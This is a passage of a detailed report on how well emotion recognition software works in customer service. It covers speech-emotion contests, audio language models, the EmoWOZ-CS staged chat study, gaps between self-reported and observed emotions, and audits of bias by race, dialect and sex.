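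A model trained mostly on neutral clips can do well in training by predicting "neutral" too often, so the teams tried several remedies. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues continued training on subsets with equal numbers of clips for each emotion. Dutta and colleagues penalised mistakes on rare emotions more heavily. Feng and colleagues joined clips of common emotions to clips of rare ones, and also ignored some of the listeners' votes for common emotions during training. Feng's two methods together raised macro-F1 only from 0.401 to 0.406. Balancing the data helped more in Task 2, where Lertpetchpun and colleagues raised the mean CCC on development data from 0.600 to 0.659.

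The winners of Task 1 gained more from training on listeners' votes instead of single labels. If three listeners heard happiness in a clip and two heard no particular emotion, the model learned to answer 60 per cent happy and 40 per cent neutral. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues went back to single labels, macro-F1 fell by about 8 per cent of its value, on average across four models. Training on votes also let them use clips on which listeners had reached no consensus. In a sales tool, the seller can then read a score of 0.6 as a rough estimate of the share of listeners who would agree.

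Finally, the winners combined 14 models, using a small model that learned how much weight to give each one for each emotion. On the team's own test data, the combination scored 0.472, compared with 0.439 for a simple vote. It scored 0.04 lower on the organisers' hidden test. A vendor that tests its software only on its own recordings may similarly overestimate how well it works.

### Which emotions stayed hard

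Dutta and colleagues published scores for each emotion on balanced development data. The table gives the F1 of their best voice model, their trained text model and the complete system.

| Emotion | Voice only | Words only | Five models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
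| Disgust | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Fear | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Contempt | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Contempt, fear and disgust were also among the rarest emotions in the training data. The text model beat the voice model on all three, perhaps because a large language model was already trained on many descriptions of frightening and disgusting things and so needs fewer labelled examples. Anger, which call centres most want to detect, was among the easier emotions, but an F1 of 0.51 still means many missed or mistaken cases. None of the eight labels covers doubt, impatience or interest, so the contest didn't measure how well software detects them.

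### Speech language models in 2026

Since the contest, researchers have tested audio language models, which generate answers to written questions about a recording. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández et al., 2026) compared several systems on 3,113 clips from a later version of MSP-Podcast. Without extra training, the best of six audio language models had a macro-F1 of 0.311. Another reached 0.357 after training on 169,000 podcast clips. A network of the type that the 2025 winners had combined scored 0.400 after training on the newer data.

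The researchers' own system scored 0.383 from sound alone, and an earlier version that also used a transcript scored 0.402. The system compares the sound with written descriptions of possible answers, so a company can add a question, such as whether the caller sounds frustrated, without retraining it. It answers 20 such questions in about 13 milliseconds. It is faster and more flexible than the 2025 systems, but not clearly more accurate. However, the audio language models in the comparison were all open models with fewer than nine billion parameters. The leading commercial models are much larger and may do better.

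Bellver-Soler and colleagues also tested whether audio language models use the sound of the voice. The best one kept 84 per cent of its score when given only the transcript. On 17 other collections of speech whose words gave no clue to the emotion, the best audio language model scored 0.281 and the researchers' system scored 0.419. On four collections whose words did reveal the emotion, the best language model scored higher. An audio language model would probably misjudge a customer who responds to a price with "Okay, that's fine" in a flat voice.

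Without extra training, every audio language model also gave probabilities that matched the listeners' votes less closely than a single set of probabilities used for every clip. A tag such as "frustrated, 0.7" from one of these models therefore wouldn't mean that seven in ten listeners would hear frustration.

In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested two audio language models on 35 collections of speech in 15 languages and found that the wording of the prompt also had a large effect on performance. For one model, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 0.20 in macro-F1 on 11 collections, and by 0.49 on one of them. A company that edits its prompt for an unrelated reason could make its emotion labels much worse without noticing.

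Larger commercial models did only moderately well on *EmoS* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in spoken conversation that covers perceiving, understanding, using and managing emotions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio averaged 54.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.6, compared with 84.8 for people and 26.4 for guessing. Both companies have since released newer models, which these results don't cover.

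### Why acted speech gives higher scores

Scores on acted speech can be much higher. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio, one of their two models, separately on each speech collection. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.660 on the acted collections and 0.401 on those from podcasts, television and online media. On one scripted English collection with four speakers, it reached 0.999.

Actors try to make an emotion easy to recognise, which a customer has no reason to do. In many acted collections they also repeat the same sentence in different emotions, so only the voice changes, and they usually record in quiet rooms. In most acted collections, the label counted as correct is the emotion the actor meant to express, whereas in podcast collections it is the emotion listeners heard.

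Researchers still rely heavily on acted speech. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, April 2026) surveyed 88 papers on speech emotion recognition. About 41 per cent of the papers used IEMOCAP, the collection of dialogues between ten actors, and four of the six most used datasets were acted. About 35 per cent used no dataset outside those six.

Wong and colleagues compared the data with the purposes researchers gave for their work, which included customer service calls, health care and voice assistants. At least one paper had used IEMOCAP for each common purpose. They found that 76 per cent of the papers studied anger but only 3 per cent studied frustration, which is surely more common among customers. Their main criticism is that the data often doesn't suit the stated purpose. They add that researchers often present the task as identifying speakers' true emotions, even when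 the labels record only how other people perceived the speakers.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the same datasets lets researchers compare their results with earlier work. Their survey also doesn't cover companies' private data, so a vendor may well have trained its software on real calls. But a buyer who reads that a method achieves 80 per cent "on a standard benchmark" should ask whether the benchmark consists of recordings of actors.

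Acting doesn't explain the whole gap. Researchers usually test only four emotions on IEMOCAP but eight on MSP-Podcast, so random guessing would be right twice as often on IEMOCAP. *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.767 for Audio Flamingo 3, the best speech language model on IEMOCAP, but only 0.433 for the best one on MELD. MELD also features actors, from the sitcom *Friends*, but it has seven emotions. A model given only the MELD transcripts scored 0.473, higher than any of the speech models. The IEMOCAP score may also be too high, because according to Zhang and colleagues, Audio Flamingo 3's training data included IEMOCAP.

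Deschamps-Berger (2021), in *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, made a fairer comparison by giving the same type of neural network the same task on both kinds of speech. The task was to distinguish angry from neutral speech in IEMOCAP and in recordings of real callers to an emergency call centre. Average accuracy across the two categories was 81.1 per cent on the actors and 76.9 per cent on the callers, a much smaller drop than the contest scores might suggest. However, people who ring an emergency line are often frightened or angry and rarely hide it, unlike a customer negotiating a discount.

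### Real telephone calls

A podcast is still very different from a call to a company. Traditional telephone systems sample sound 8,000 times a second, which removes frequencies above 4,000 hertz, including some of the detail in a voice. Podcasters usually have better microphones, and they speak for an audience. Callers may be in a car or a noisy kitchen, and they often talk at the same time as the agent. If the recording puts both people on one channel, software first has to separate their voices, or it may attribute the agent's laugh to the customer.

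Good data from real calls is scarce. *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021) reports that almost no databases of real emotions have proper expert ratings. The study used call-centre recordings that experts had labelled according to whether the customer got the service they asked for. This is easier to check than an emotion, and a company may care about it more. But it doesn't measure emotion, because a customer can get a refund and still be furious about a delay.

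Yajing Feng (2023), in *End-to-End Continuous Speech Emotion Recognition*, built a large set of recordings from real customer service calls. To capture subtle changes, annotators rated emotion on continuous scales instead of choosing a category. They also noted the context. Continuous ratings suit sales better than the contest's eight labels, since a customer may become slightly less pleased over several minutes without sounding angry.

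*Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023) reports experiments in rating call-centre conversations on a single scale from satisfaction to frustration. The words contributed most to recognising satisfaction. This agrees with what Tzeng and colleagues say about valence, and it favours products like Zoom's that analyse only a transcript, provided the transcript is accurate. A company that gets most of the useful information from the words has less reason to analyse customers' voices as well.

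More recent studies come from health care, where patients, like customers, are not acting. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) uses telephone calls in which an automated agent followed up with eye patients. The researchers picked calls in which patients had given low ratings or said they didn't want to talk to a machine, since these were likely to contain frustration. Even so, annotators heard frustration in only 140 of 714 patient turns (19.6 per cent). The share would presumably be lower in an ordinary set of calls.

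The annotators agreed about as often on these calls as on acted speech, and they were unanimous on 75 per cent of one-word turns. So people can often agree that a caller sounds frustrated, even over a telephone and from very little speech. If software fails at this, the quality of the line alone would not explain the failure.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) compares three free models on 65 clips of conversations at a clinic, most of them neutral. All three recognised over 84 per cent of the neutral clips but missed most or all of the anger, fear and surprise. 65 clips are too few to estimate precisely how often the models fail. The choice of measure clearly matters, because the models were 55 to 62 per cent accurate by one measure and 91 to 93 per cent by another on the same clips.

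The higher figures come from measures that treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question. If 2 of the 65 clips contain fear and a model labels no clips as fear, it is right about the other 63. Its accuracy for fear is therefore 97 per cent, even though it missed both clips that contain fear.

### How many alerts would be right

A call centre might use such software to alert a supervisor when a caller is angry. Suppose that 5 per cent of callers are angry, that the software catches 80 per cent of them, and that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, but they are generous compared with the contest results. For 1,000 callers:

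| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not angry | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or about 30 per cent, are correct. The software is fairly good at telling the two groups apart, but the calm group has 19 times as many callers, so false alerts about calm callers outnumber the correct alerts.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many callers are angry. On a complaints line where 20 per cent of callers are angry, about two thirds of the same software's alerts would be correct. On the 5 per cent line, halving the false alarms would raise the share of correct alerts to only 46 per cent. The network that Deschamps-Berger tested on emergency calls would do worse. If it recognised angry and neutral callers equally well, at 76.9 per cent each, about 15 per cent of its alerts on that line would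 be correct.

A live system has a further problem because it checks the same caller many times. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a calm caller's turns, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 26 per cent of calm callers at least once in a 30-turn call. In practice the mistakes are probably not independent, because the system may repeatedly flag someone with a naturally loud voice and never flag most other calm callers.

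Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the company does with an alert. If a supervisor just listens to the call for a few seconds, 95 false alarms in 1,000 calls may be acceptable if the system also finds 40 angry customers. If the software saves "angry customer" to a permanent record, the records of 95 people will be wrong.

### A vendor's 92 per cent

CallHippo, which sells automated voice agents, advertises much higher accuracy than the Interspeech winners, who scored 43 per cent with eight emotions. According to CallHippo's *AI Voice Agent Emotion Recognition*, its software identifies a caller's emotional state "with 92% accuracy within the first 15 seconds" and distinguishes more than 15 states, including frustration and anxiety.

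The comparison doesn't show that CallHippo's software is twice as good, or that the company's claim is false. CallHippo gives no test set and doesn't say who decided what the callers felt. If most of its test calls were neutral, a high score would be easy to get, whereas the Interspeech organisers gave every emotion the same number of clips. Feng and colleagues' results show the effect of the mix. On development data with its natural mix of emotions, their combination of three systems had an accuracy of 57 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.431. CallHippo's software may still be more accurate, because it also uses the customer's history and the purpose of the call, which the contest's systems didn't have.

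"Accuracy" could also mean several things. In the example of the angry callers, the software is right about 895 of the 1,000 callers, so the vendor could truthfully advertise almost 90 per cent accuracy, though 70 per cent of the alerts are false. A company considering such a product would learn more by having people label a few hundred of its own calls, then counting how many angry callers the software found and how many of its alerts were right.

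## Written customer service chats: the EmoWOZ-CS experiment

People who label a company's calls or chats can report only how a customer seems to feel. To check those labels against what the customer felt, researchers need customers who will label their own messages, and companies rarely have such customers. Sofie Labat, Thomas Demeester and Véronique Hoste of Ghent University therefore staged more than 2,000 written customer service chats, a collection they named EmoWOZ-CS. They published the results in November 2025 in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*.

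"WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, a research method in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine. The researchers told 179 participants that they would be chatting with automatic customer service agents, but eight student workers typed the replies.

### How the experiment worked

Each participant had 12 chats, each based on a short description of a problem with an airline, an online shop, a travel website or a telecoms company. In one, the airline has lost a suitcase full of souvenirs on the way home from Miami. In another, the customer wants to end a phone subscription before spending two years abroad. Half of the 208 problems were unpleasant and half were neutral. None were pleasant, because people in a pilot study had found it unnatural to contact a chatbot with good news.

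The operators also had an instruction, hidden from the participants, to leave the customer in a positive, neutral or negative mood. They wrote their replies freely but had to label each one with the strategy it used, such as an apology, an explanation or a misunderstanding. Real chatbots sometimes give bad answers, so the researchers had operators upset some customers on purpose to collect examples that could help a system avoid such answers.

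This produced 2,148 chats with 23,706 messages. After finishing all 12 chats, participants went back to their first one and labelled their own messages. They could choose from ten emotions, "neutral" and an option for anything else. Outside observers labelled the customers' messages in every chat from the same list. For one chat per participant, 838 messages in all, three observers labelled each message separately so that the researchers could measure how well the observers agreed.

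The observers labelled 49 per cent of customer messages neutral. The next most common labels were desire, at 18.5 per cent, and gratitude, at 14.5 per cent. Annoyance and anger each appeared in about 7 per cent of messages, even though a third of the chats were meant to end badly.

### Observers agreed with one another more than with the customers

The observers agreed moderately with one another when labelling emotions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their agreement with the customers' own labels was only about 0.21.

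The gap also appears for each individual emotion. In the table, "overlap" means the number of messages that both the customer and an observer labelled with an emotion, as a share of the messages that at least one of them labelled with it.

| Label | Agreement among observers (alpha) | Overlap between observer and customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 28% |
| Neutral | 0.65 | 41% |
| Anger | 0.55 | 23% |
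| Joy | 0.46 | 13% |
| Annoyance | 0.31 | 15% |

Gratitude is the most striking case. The observers almost always agreed on which messages expressed it, probably because customers had typed "thank you". But for 56 per cent of the messages that either the observer or the customer labelled as gratitude, only the observer chose that label, so customers confirmed only about a third of the observers' gratitude labels. A company that checked its labels by asking a second observer would have missed this disagreement with customers.

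Observers added desire even more often. In 91 per cent of the cases where either side chose it, only the observer did. Someone who writes "I want my money back" may not think of wanting as an emotion. Labat and colleagues point out that psychologists don't usually treat desire as a basic emotion either. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means, especially since only the observers had training.

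Observers usually missed fear, relief and admiration. In more than 70 per cent of the cases where either the customer or the observers chose one of these labels, only the customer did. Where customers reported relief, observers tended to see gratitude or joy instead. This mistake is easy to make because a customer whose suitcase has turned up will probably write "thank you so much" whether she feels grateful or relieved. But relief implies that she had been worried, which the company might want to know. The figures for relief and admiration are rough, since observers used these labels only a few times in this part of the data.

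Customers and observers both chose anger in only 23 per cent of the messages where either did. Different definitions can't easily explain this, because most people understand anger in much the same way. Customers sometimes reported annoyance in messages that observers considered neutral, as one would expect from people who stay polite when a chatbot frustrates them.

### Why a model trained on observers' labels has the same problem

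If the observers label every "thank you" as gratitude, a classifier trained on their labels learns to do the same. The labels don't record that many of these customers were relieved or felt little.

Labat and colleagues merged the labels "relief" and "admiration" with "joy" before training their models, because observers had found each in only about 30 of the 10,858 messages. The models therefore can't label a message as relief or admiration, however clearly the customer expresses it.

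The usual test scores a model against the observers' own labels, so it doesn't reveal where those labels differ from what customers say they felt. The Ghent model that detects emotions in Dutch messages had a high F1 score for gratitude, 0.90. But if customers confirm only a third of the observers' gratitude labels, a model that reproduces those labels well will be wrong about most of the gratitude it reports.

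El-Tawil and colleagues, who found a similar gap for voice in spoken monologues, also tested models that read only the transcript. For valence, one text model had a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.64 with observers' ratings but only 0.31 with the speakers' own. Further training on actors' ratings of themselves raised one text model's score slightly, to 0.34, but lowered the other's, and the voice model's score fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Actors' self-reports are apparently a poor substitute for those of people who aren't acting.

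### Detecting the present emotion and predicting the next one

Labat and colleagues trained models to detect the emotion in a message and to predict the emotion in the customer's next message before she wrote it, using her previous message and the operator's reply. Prediction would be more useful in a live assistant, which could warn an operator that a reply was likely to annoy the customer. The researchers tested each model only on participants whose messages were not in its training data.

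The models detected emotions fairly well, with 74 per cent accuracy in both Dutch and English. The English text was a corrected machine translation of the Dutch. Macro-F1, which counts every emotion equally, was only about 0.43, because the models did badly on rare emotions.

To predict emotions, the researchers combined a model that read the operator's reply with one that read the customer's previous message. Accuracy was 55 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent that always answering "neutral" would have achieved. When predicting valence on a five-point scale, the combined model was right about 66 per cent of the time, while always choosing the middle of the scale would have been right 65 per cent of the time.

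Almost all of the information useful for predicting the customer's next emotion came from the operator's reply. A model given only this reply was 53 per cent accurate, while one given only the customer's previous message was 49 per cent accurate in Dutch, slightly worse than always predicting "neutral".

The researchers also gave the prediction task to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, without training it on any of the chats. The table shows F1 scores for the Dutch chats.

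| Emotion | Detecting the present emotion | Predicting the next, trained models | Predicting the next, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Desire | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Joy | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Disappointment | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Anger | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Annoyance | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Confusion | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
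| Fear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

GPT-5 nano's accuracy was only 16 per cent in Dutch and 21 per cent in English, mostly because it rarely predicted "neutral". But it predicted anger and annoyance better than the trained models did. The researchers suggest that it may have been detecting negative feelings that customers had but didn't express, and that these predictions were counted as wrong because the labels record only what observers saw. This is possible, but the model may instead have predicted negative emotions too often. The customers' own labels could help to settle this, but the researchers scored the models only against the observers' labels. Larger and newer models would probably do better.

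### What the operators' replies achieved

About half of the chats ended with the customer in the intended mood. The researchers checked this in chats with at least four customer messages, using observers' ratings of the customer's mood in the last quarter of each chat. The ratings matched the instruction in 51.8 per cent of chats meant to end positively, 49.0 per cent of those meant to end neutrally and 51.3 per cent of those meant to end negatively.

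These figures overstate the operators' success. Chats with positive and neutral targets ended in almost the same mix of moods, and the operators said they found it hard to steer towards one rather than the other. Trying to cheer customers up therefore achieved little more than ordinary service did, although upsetting them was much easier. The experiment had no group of operators without a target, so it can't show exactly how much the steering changed customers' moods.

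The researchers also compared each kind of reply with the labels on the customer's next turn. Gratitude made up 34.5 per cent of the labels after an explanation, 23.5 per cent after an apology and 11.3 per cent after an expression of empathy. Referring the customer to a human colleague was one of only two strategies that drew gratitude more often than a neutral answer. Anger or annoyance followed apologies about 11 per cent of the time and expressions of empathy about 10 per cent of the time.

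Poor replies had the clearest effect. A socially inappropriate reply, such as a remark that the customer's questions were stupid, led to anger 24 per cent of the time. When an operator pretended to misunderstand, 24 per cent of the labels were desire, presumably because the customer had to ask again. Anger, annoyance, disappointment, confusion and desire made up more than 55 per cent of the labels after poor replies.

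The experiment doesn't show that apologies don't work, because operators chose when to apologise and may well have done so mainly when a customer was already annoyed. Participants also thought they were talking to a machine, whose sympathy may seem hollow. A referral often ends the chat, when people say thank you anyway.

The gratitude labels are also a weak measure, because observers assigned them. If customers confirm only a third of such labels, the high figure for explanations may partly reflect people thanking someone for information, whether or not they feel better. The finding about anger is more reliable because the difference between good and bad replies is much larger, but customers and observers often disagreed about anger too.

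### How far the results apply to real customers

Participants were playing a part and had not really lost a suitcase, so some may have labelled what a customer in that situation would feel instead of what they felt themselves. Real customers have money at stake, which could make their emotions easier to see in their messages. But they may also have reasons to hide their feelings, for instance while negotiating a price, so it is hard to say whether observers would do better or worse with them.

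Participants labelled their first chat from memory, after completing 11 more. The 12 chats took about an hour and a half, and the later ones could have changed how participants remembered the first. Participants could reread their messages, which helps with remembering what happened but may also have led them to judge their words much as an observer would. If so, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

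The operators also recruited participants from their own social circles, so over 83 per cent were aged 18 to 26, and three quarters were women. Forty-seven of the 179 participants strongly suspected or knew that a human was replying, some because the operator had accidentally told them. A student who guesses that a friend is typing the rude replies might be more amused than angry. The chats took place before ChatGPT came out, and people now expect more from a chatbot.

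Two of the three observers had worked as operators in the experiment, and the third was the study's lead author, so they probably agreed with one another more than strangers would have. Because the chats contained only text, the observers also couldn't hear voices or see faces.

### Posts that people wrote for themselves

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, avoided role play by using real social media posts. They asked 123 people in the United States to submit posts from the past year and to select every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also labelled the posts.

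The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels. Macro-F1 was 0.32 for people similar to the author, 0.28 for people who were different and 0.40 for the language models. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that authors had reported, 50 per cent compared with 29 per cent for similar people. When they named an emotion, the models were no more reliable than similar people. Both had an average precision of 0.38, meaning that the author hadn't reported well over half of the emotions they named.

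Li and colleagues merged the 27 emotion labels into seven broad groups to test whether people were confusing similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. The scores rose to 0.47, 0.45 and 0.54, so this confusion explains some of the errors, but far from all of them.

As in the Ghent chats, observers did best when the emotion was in the words. They had little trouble with posts in which the writer used "happy" or "thank you". But one person who only introduced a pet dove named Toki had chosen love, excitement and optimism, and the text showed little sign of these. Other posts were replies in discussions that the observers couldn't see. Some writers also chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional.

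The language models were particularly bad at recognising neutral posts. Authors labelled about 6 per cent of their own posts neutral, while the models labelled only 0.1 per cent neutral. GPT-5 nano showed the same tendency in the Ghent experiment. In customer service, where about half of messages are neutral, software with this tendency would detect emotion in many messages that have none.

This study has weaknesses too. People labelled their own posts, some up to a year old, and the researchers thought that 9 per cent of the labels clearly didn't fit. People were also asked what each post expressed, which isn't quite the same as what they felt when writing it. But this should have made the task easier, because people usually want readers to understand what they express.

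### Newer language models and self-reports

More recent tests have had mixed results. For *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), Shu, Joshi and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, as in "I feel panicked". They hid the emotion word and asked 14 language models, including GPT-4o, to fill it in. The models seldom chose the exact word, though some chose one that expressed a similar basic emotion. Because there were 251 possible emotions, an inexact answer may still be useful.

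Models infer emotions better when people tell the whole story. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real events from people in Britain and the United States, who also labelled how they had felt. For half of the accounts, five observers each guessed the narrator's emotions. The table shows average F1 scores per story.

| | Negative emotions | Positive emotions |
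|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The two models beat the human observers on negative emotions, which is useful to a company that wants to find unhappy customers. They did worse than the observers on positive emotions by this measure, but about as well when the researchers pooled the labels across all stories. The models often missed that narrators felt hopeful or grateful. In the Ghent result, by contrast, observers saw too much gratitude, perhaps because customers type "thank you" out of politeness, while people telling a story can feel grateful without writing the word.

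These accounts, which people wrote specifically to describe an emotional event, averaged about 95 words or word fragments. The average customer message in the Ghent chats had about 12. Asking a model to guess what a short message leaves out may not help. When Sun and colleagues gave models the guesses those models had made about how the narrator interpreted the event, most did worse on negative emotions, and GPT-5.2's score fell by about 0.10. The models tended to exaggerate emotions in these guesses, which may have led them to choose the wrong labels.

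Emotions are even harder to infer from conversations. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people had 200 chats with language models and tagged changes in their own emotions as they went along, so the tags depended less on memory. The researchers asked 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to predict the tags. The models' F1 scores were between 0.11 and 0.14 for exact matches, and no higher than 0.28 with partial credit for similar emotions.

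These scores are very low, but tagging was optional, so a model could lose marks for detecting a real emotion that the person hadn't tagged. The researchers also didn't measure how well human observers would have predicted the emotions. The choice of model made little difference, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did about as well as the largest ones. This suggests that the messages often don't contain enough information, in which case a more capable model would not help much.

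### Customer satisfaction may be easier to infer

A company may only want to know whether a customer was satisfied, not whether she felt relieved or grateful, and many companies already ask for a rating at the end of a chat. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) reports a test in which a language model estimated customers' satisfaction from the transcripts of 8,880 real service conversations. The estimates correlated at about 0.65 with the customers' own ratings. This is much better than most of the results for emotions, probably because a transcript usually shows whether the company solved the problem.

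Exact ratings are still difficult to predict from text. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 guessed how 9,977 baseball fans had rated their day at the stadium on an 11-point scale, using survey comments the fans had written specifically to describe that experience. Even so, its guesses were exactly right for about a third of the fans and no more than one point off for two thirds. On average, the guesses were about a point too low.

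*What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) compares estimated satisfaction with ordinary sentiment analysis. In 3,911 real support conversations with customer ratings, estimated satisfaction matched whether the rating was good or bad 91 per cent of the time. Sentiment analysis matched only 74 per cent of the time, because it often classified a conversation as negative when the customer went on to give a good rating. Customers have to describe a problem to get it fixed, and the description sounds negative even if they end up pleased.

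But only 9 per cent of the ratings were low, so a system that assumed every customer was satisfied would also have been right 91 per cent of the time. Both methods found only about 30 per cent of the dissatisfied customers. If all these figures were calculated with the same cutoff, roughly half of the warnings based on estimated satisfaction were right, compared with about one in eight of those based on sentiment. Estimated satisfaction is therefore much better for deciding which customers to call back.

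Ratings also come from an unusual group of customers. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, only 6 per cent of customers left one. The model's estimates suggest that those who didn't were less satisfied, with an average of 2.91 compared with 3.62 for those who did. If these estimates are roughly right, a company that checks its software against the ratings it receives is testing it mostly on its happier customers.

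## Audits of errors by race, sex, age, dialect, culture and disability

An average score can hide large differences between groups of customers. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018), a well-known early audit, tested for such differences in two commercial services that scored emotions in photographs, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. It used 400 official portraits of NBA players from the 2016–17 season. The players were all men of similar age and build, in similar clothes and facing the camera, which left fewer explanations other than race for a gap in the scores.

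Face++ and Microsoft's service both gave Black players more negative scores than white players. In *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, Rhue reports that Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry on average, and that Microsoft scored them as three times as contemptuous. She compares two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ gave them almost the same smile score, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 39.2 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 59.7 per cent happy and 0.13 per cent angry.

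Face++ scored Black players as angrier even when Rhue compared players who smiled equally. Microsoft's service showed a racial gap when a player's expression was ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smile widened. That gap could still affect video sales calls, since few buyers smile widely while they listen to a price.

Rhue compared scores rather than errors because nobody had asked the players how they felt. A threefold difference in contempt scores may also be small in absolute terms if the scores are tiny. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its face service, so nobody can repeat the Microsoft half of the audit on the current product.

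### Smiling faces that software calls negative

Later software shows a similar pattern, at least in open models. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two such models on FairFace, a large set of photographs that observers had labelled by race. They sampled 2,650 predictions and checked which people were smiling or had a neutral face. The table covers only the faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted.

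| Race, as observers saw it | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% | 56% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% | 73% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% | 79% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% | 83% |
| Black | 33% | 51% | 84% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% | 89% |

A smile is poor evidence of anger, even though it doesn't prove that someone is happy. The models therefore did badly on every group, and worse on most other groups than on white people. For smiling faces, the difference between the results for Latino and white people was small enough to be due to chance.

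These percentages are shares of the negative labels, not false alarm rates, so they don't show what share of smiling Black people the models labelled negative. A group that smiles more often in photographs would have a higher percentage even if the software treated everyone alike.

Uniphore's software also scores the sentiment and empathy of sellers, who appear on the same recordings as customers. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022) that research shows African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions before others see them as equally positive. She said a sales associate might have to be "just over the top friendly" to come across as pleasant. If the software has a similar bias, a Black seller could get a lower score for the same behaviour.

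### Anger in African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, including double negatives and the use of "be" for habitual actions. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested how well text models recognise emotion in it. The study used 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, about half rich in features of the dialect. Three African Americans who speak the dialect labelled those tweets, and a larger group labelled the rest.

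SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of the anger-free tweets in general American English and 60 per cent of those in African American English. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made this error in only about 12 per cent of such tweets overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for African American English as for general American English. It also missed joy four times as often in African American English.

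The usual summary scores did not show this. Averaged over all emotions, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.70 on the whole sample, and 0.57 and 0.69 on the tweets rich in dialect. A company that compared only these averages would conclude that the model performs equally well on both kinds of English.

Swearing accounts for some of the difference. Labels from the models and from annotators outside the community depended more on profanity than the three speakers' labels did. Someone who knows the dialect can more easily tell when a swear word is friendly. Dorn and colleagues give the milder example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but is often banter among African Americans.

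The 60 per cent figure is not a forecast for customer service, because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and customers probably swear less at a company than at their friends. Three people also cannot represent a whole community, and about a quarter of the tweets rich in dialect had only one annotator. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a low cutoff that probably produced many false alarms in both kinds of English. The gap for GPT-4o-mini is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that cutoff.

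Automatic transcription is another source of error in calls. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research that found Zoom's automatic captions significantly less accurate for African American English. Zoom's sales software works from transcripts, so any similar mistakes in them could affect a customer's sentiment score.

### Women's and men's voices

For speech, gaps between women and men are usually small on average but can be large for a particular emotion. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five speech language models on English dialogue from *Friends* and matching German and Japanese speech. When the models had only the sound, their accuracy for female and male speakers differed by 1 to 5 percentage points. The share of each emotion that they detected differed more, by 3 to 10 points on average.

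Adding a transcript narrowed the overall gap between the sexes for three models and widened it for two, including a small OpenAI audio model. Pang and colleagues report only the size of each gap, not which sex the models did worse on. Ultravox had the smallest gap on sound alone but also the lowest F1 score, 27 out of 100, and a model can look fair because it does badly for everyone.

In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 models on six speech datasets. Most recognised women's emotions slightly better than men's overall. But on Mandarin podcasts, the average F1 score for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, while the score for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. On English podcasts, the same types of model had gaps of only 2 or 3 points in these two categories. A result from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of which customers a product will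 misread on another company's calls.

### Accents

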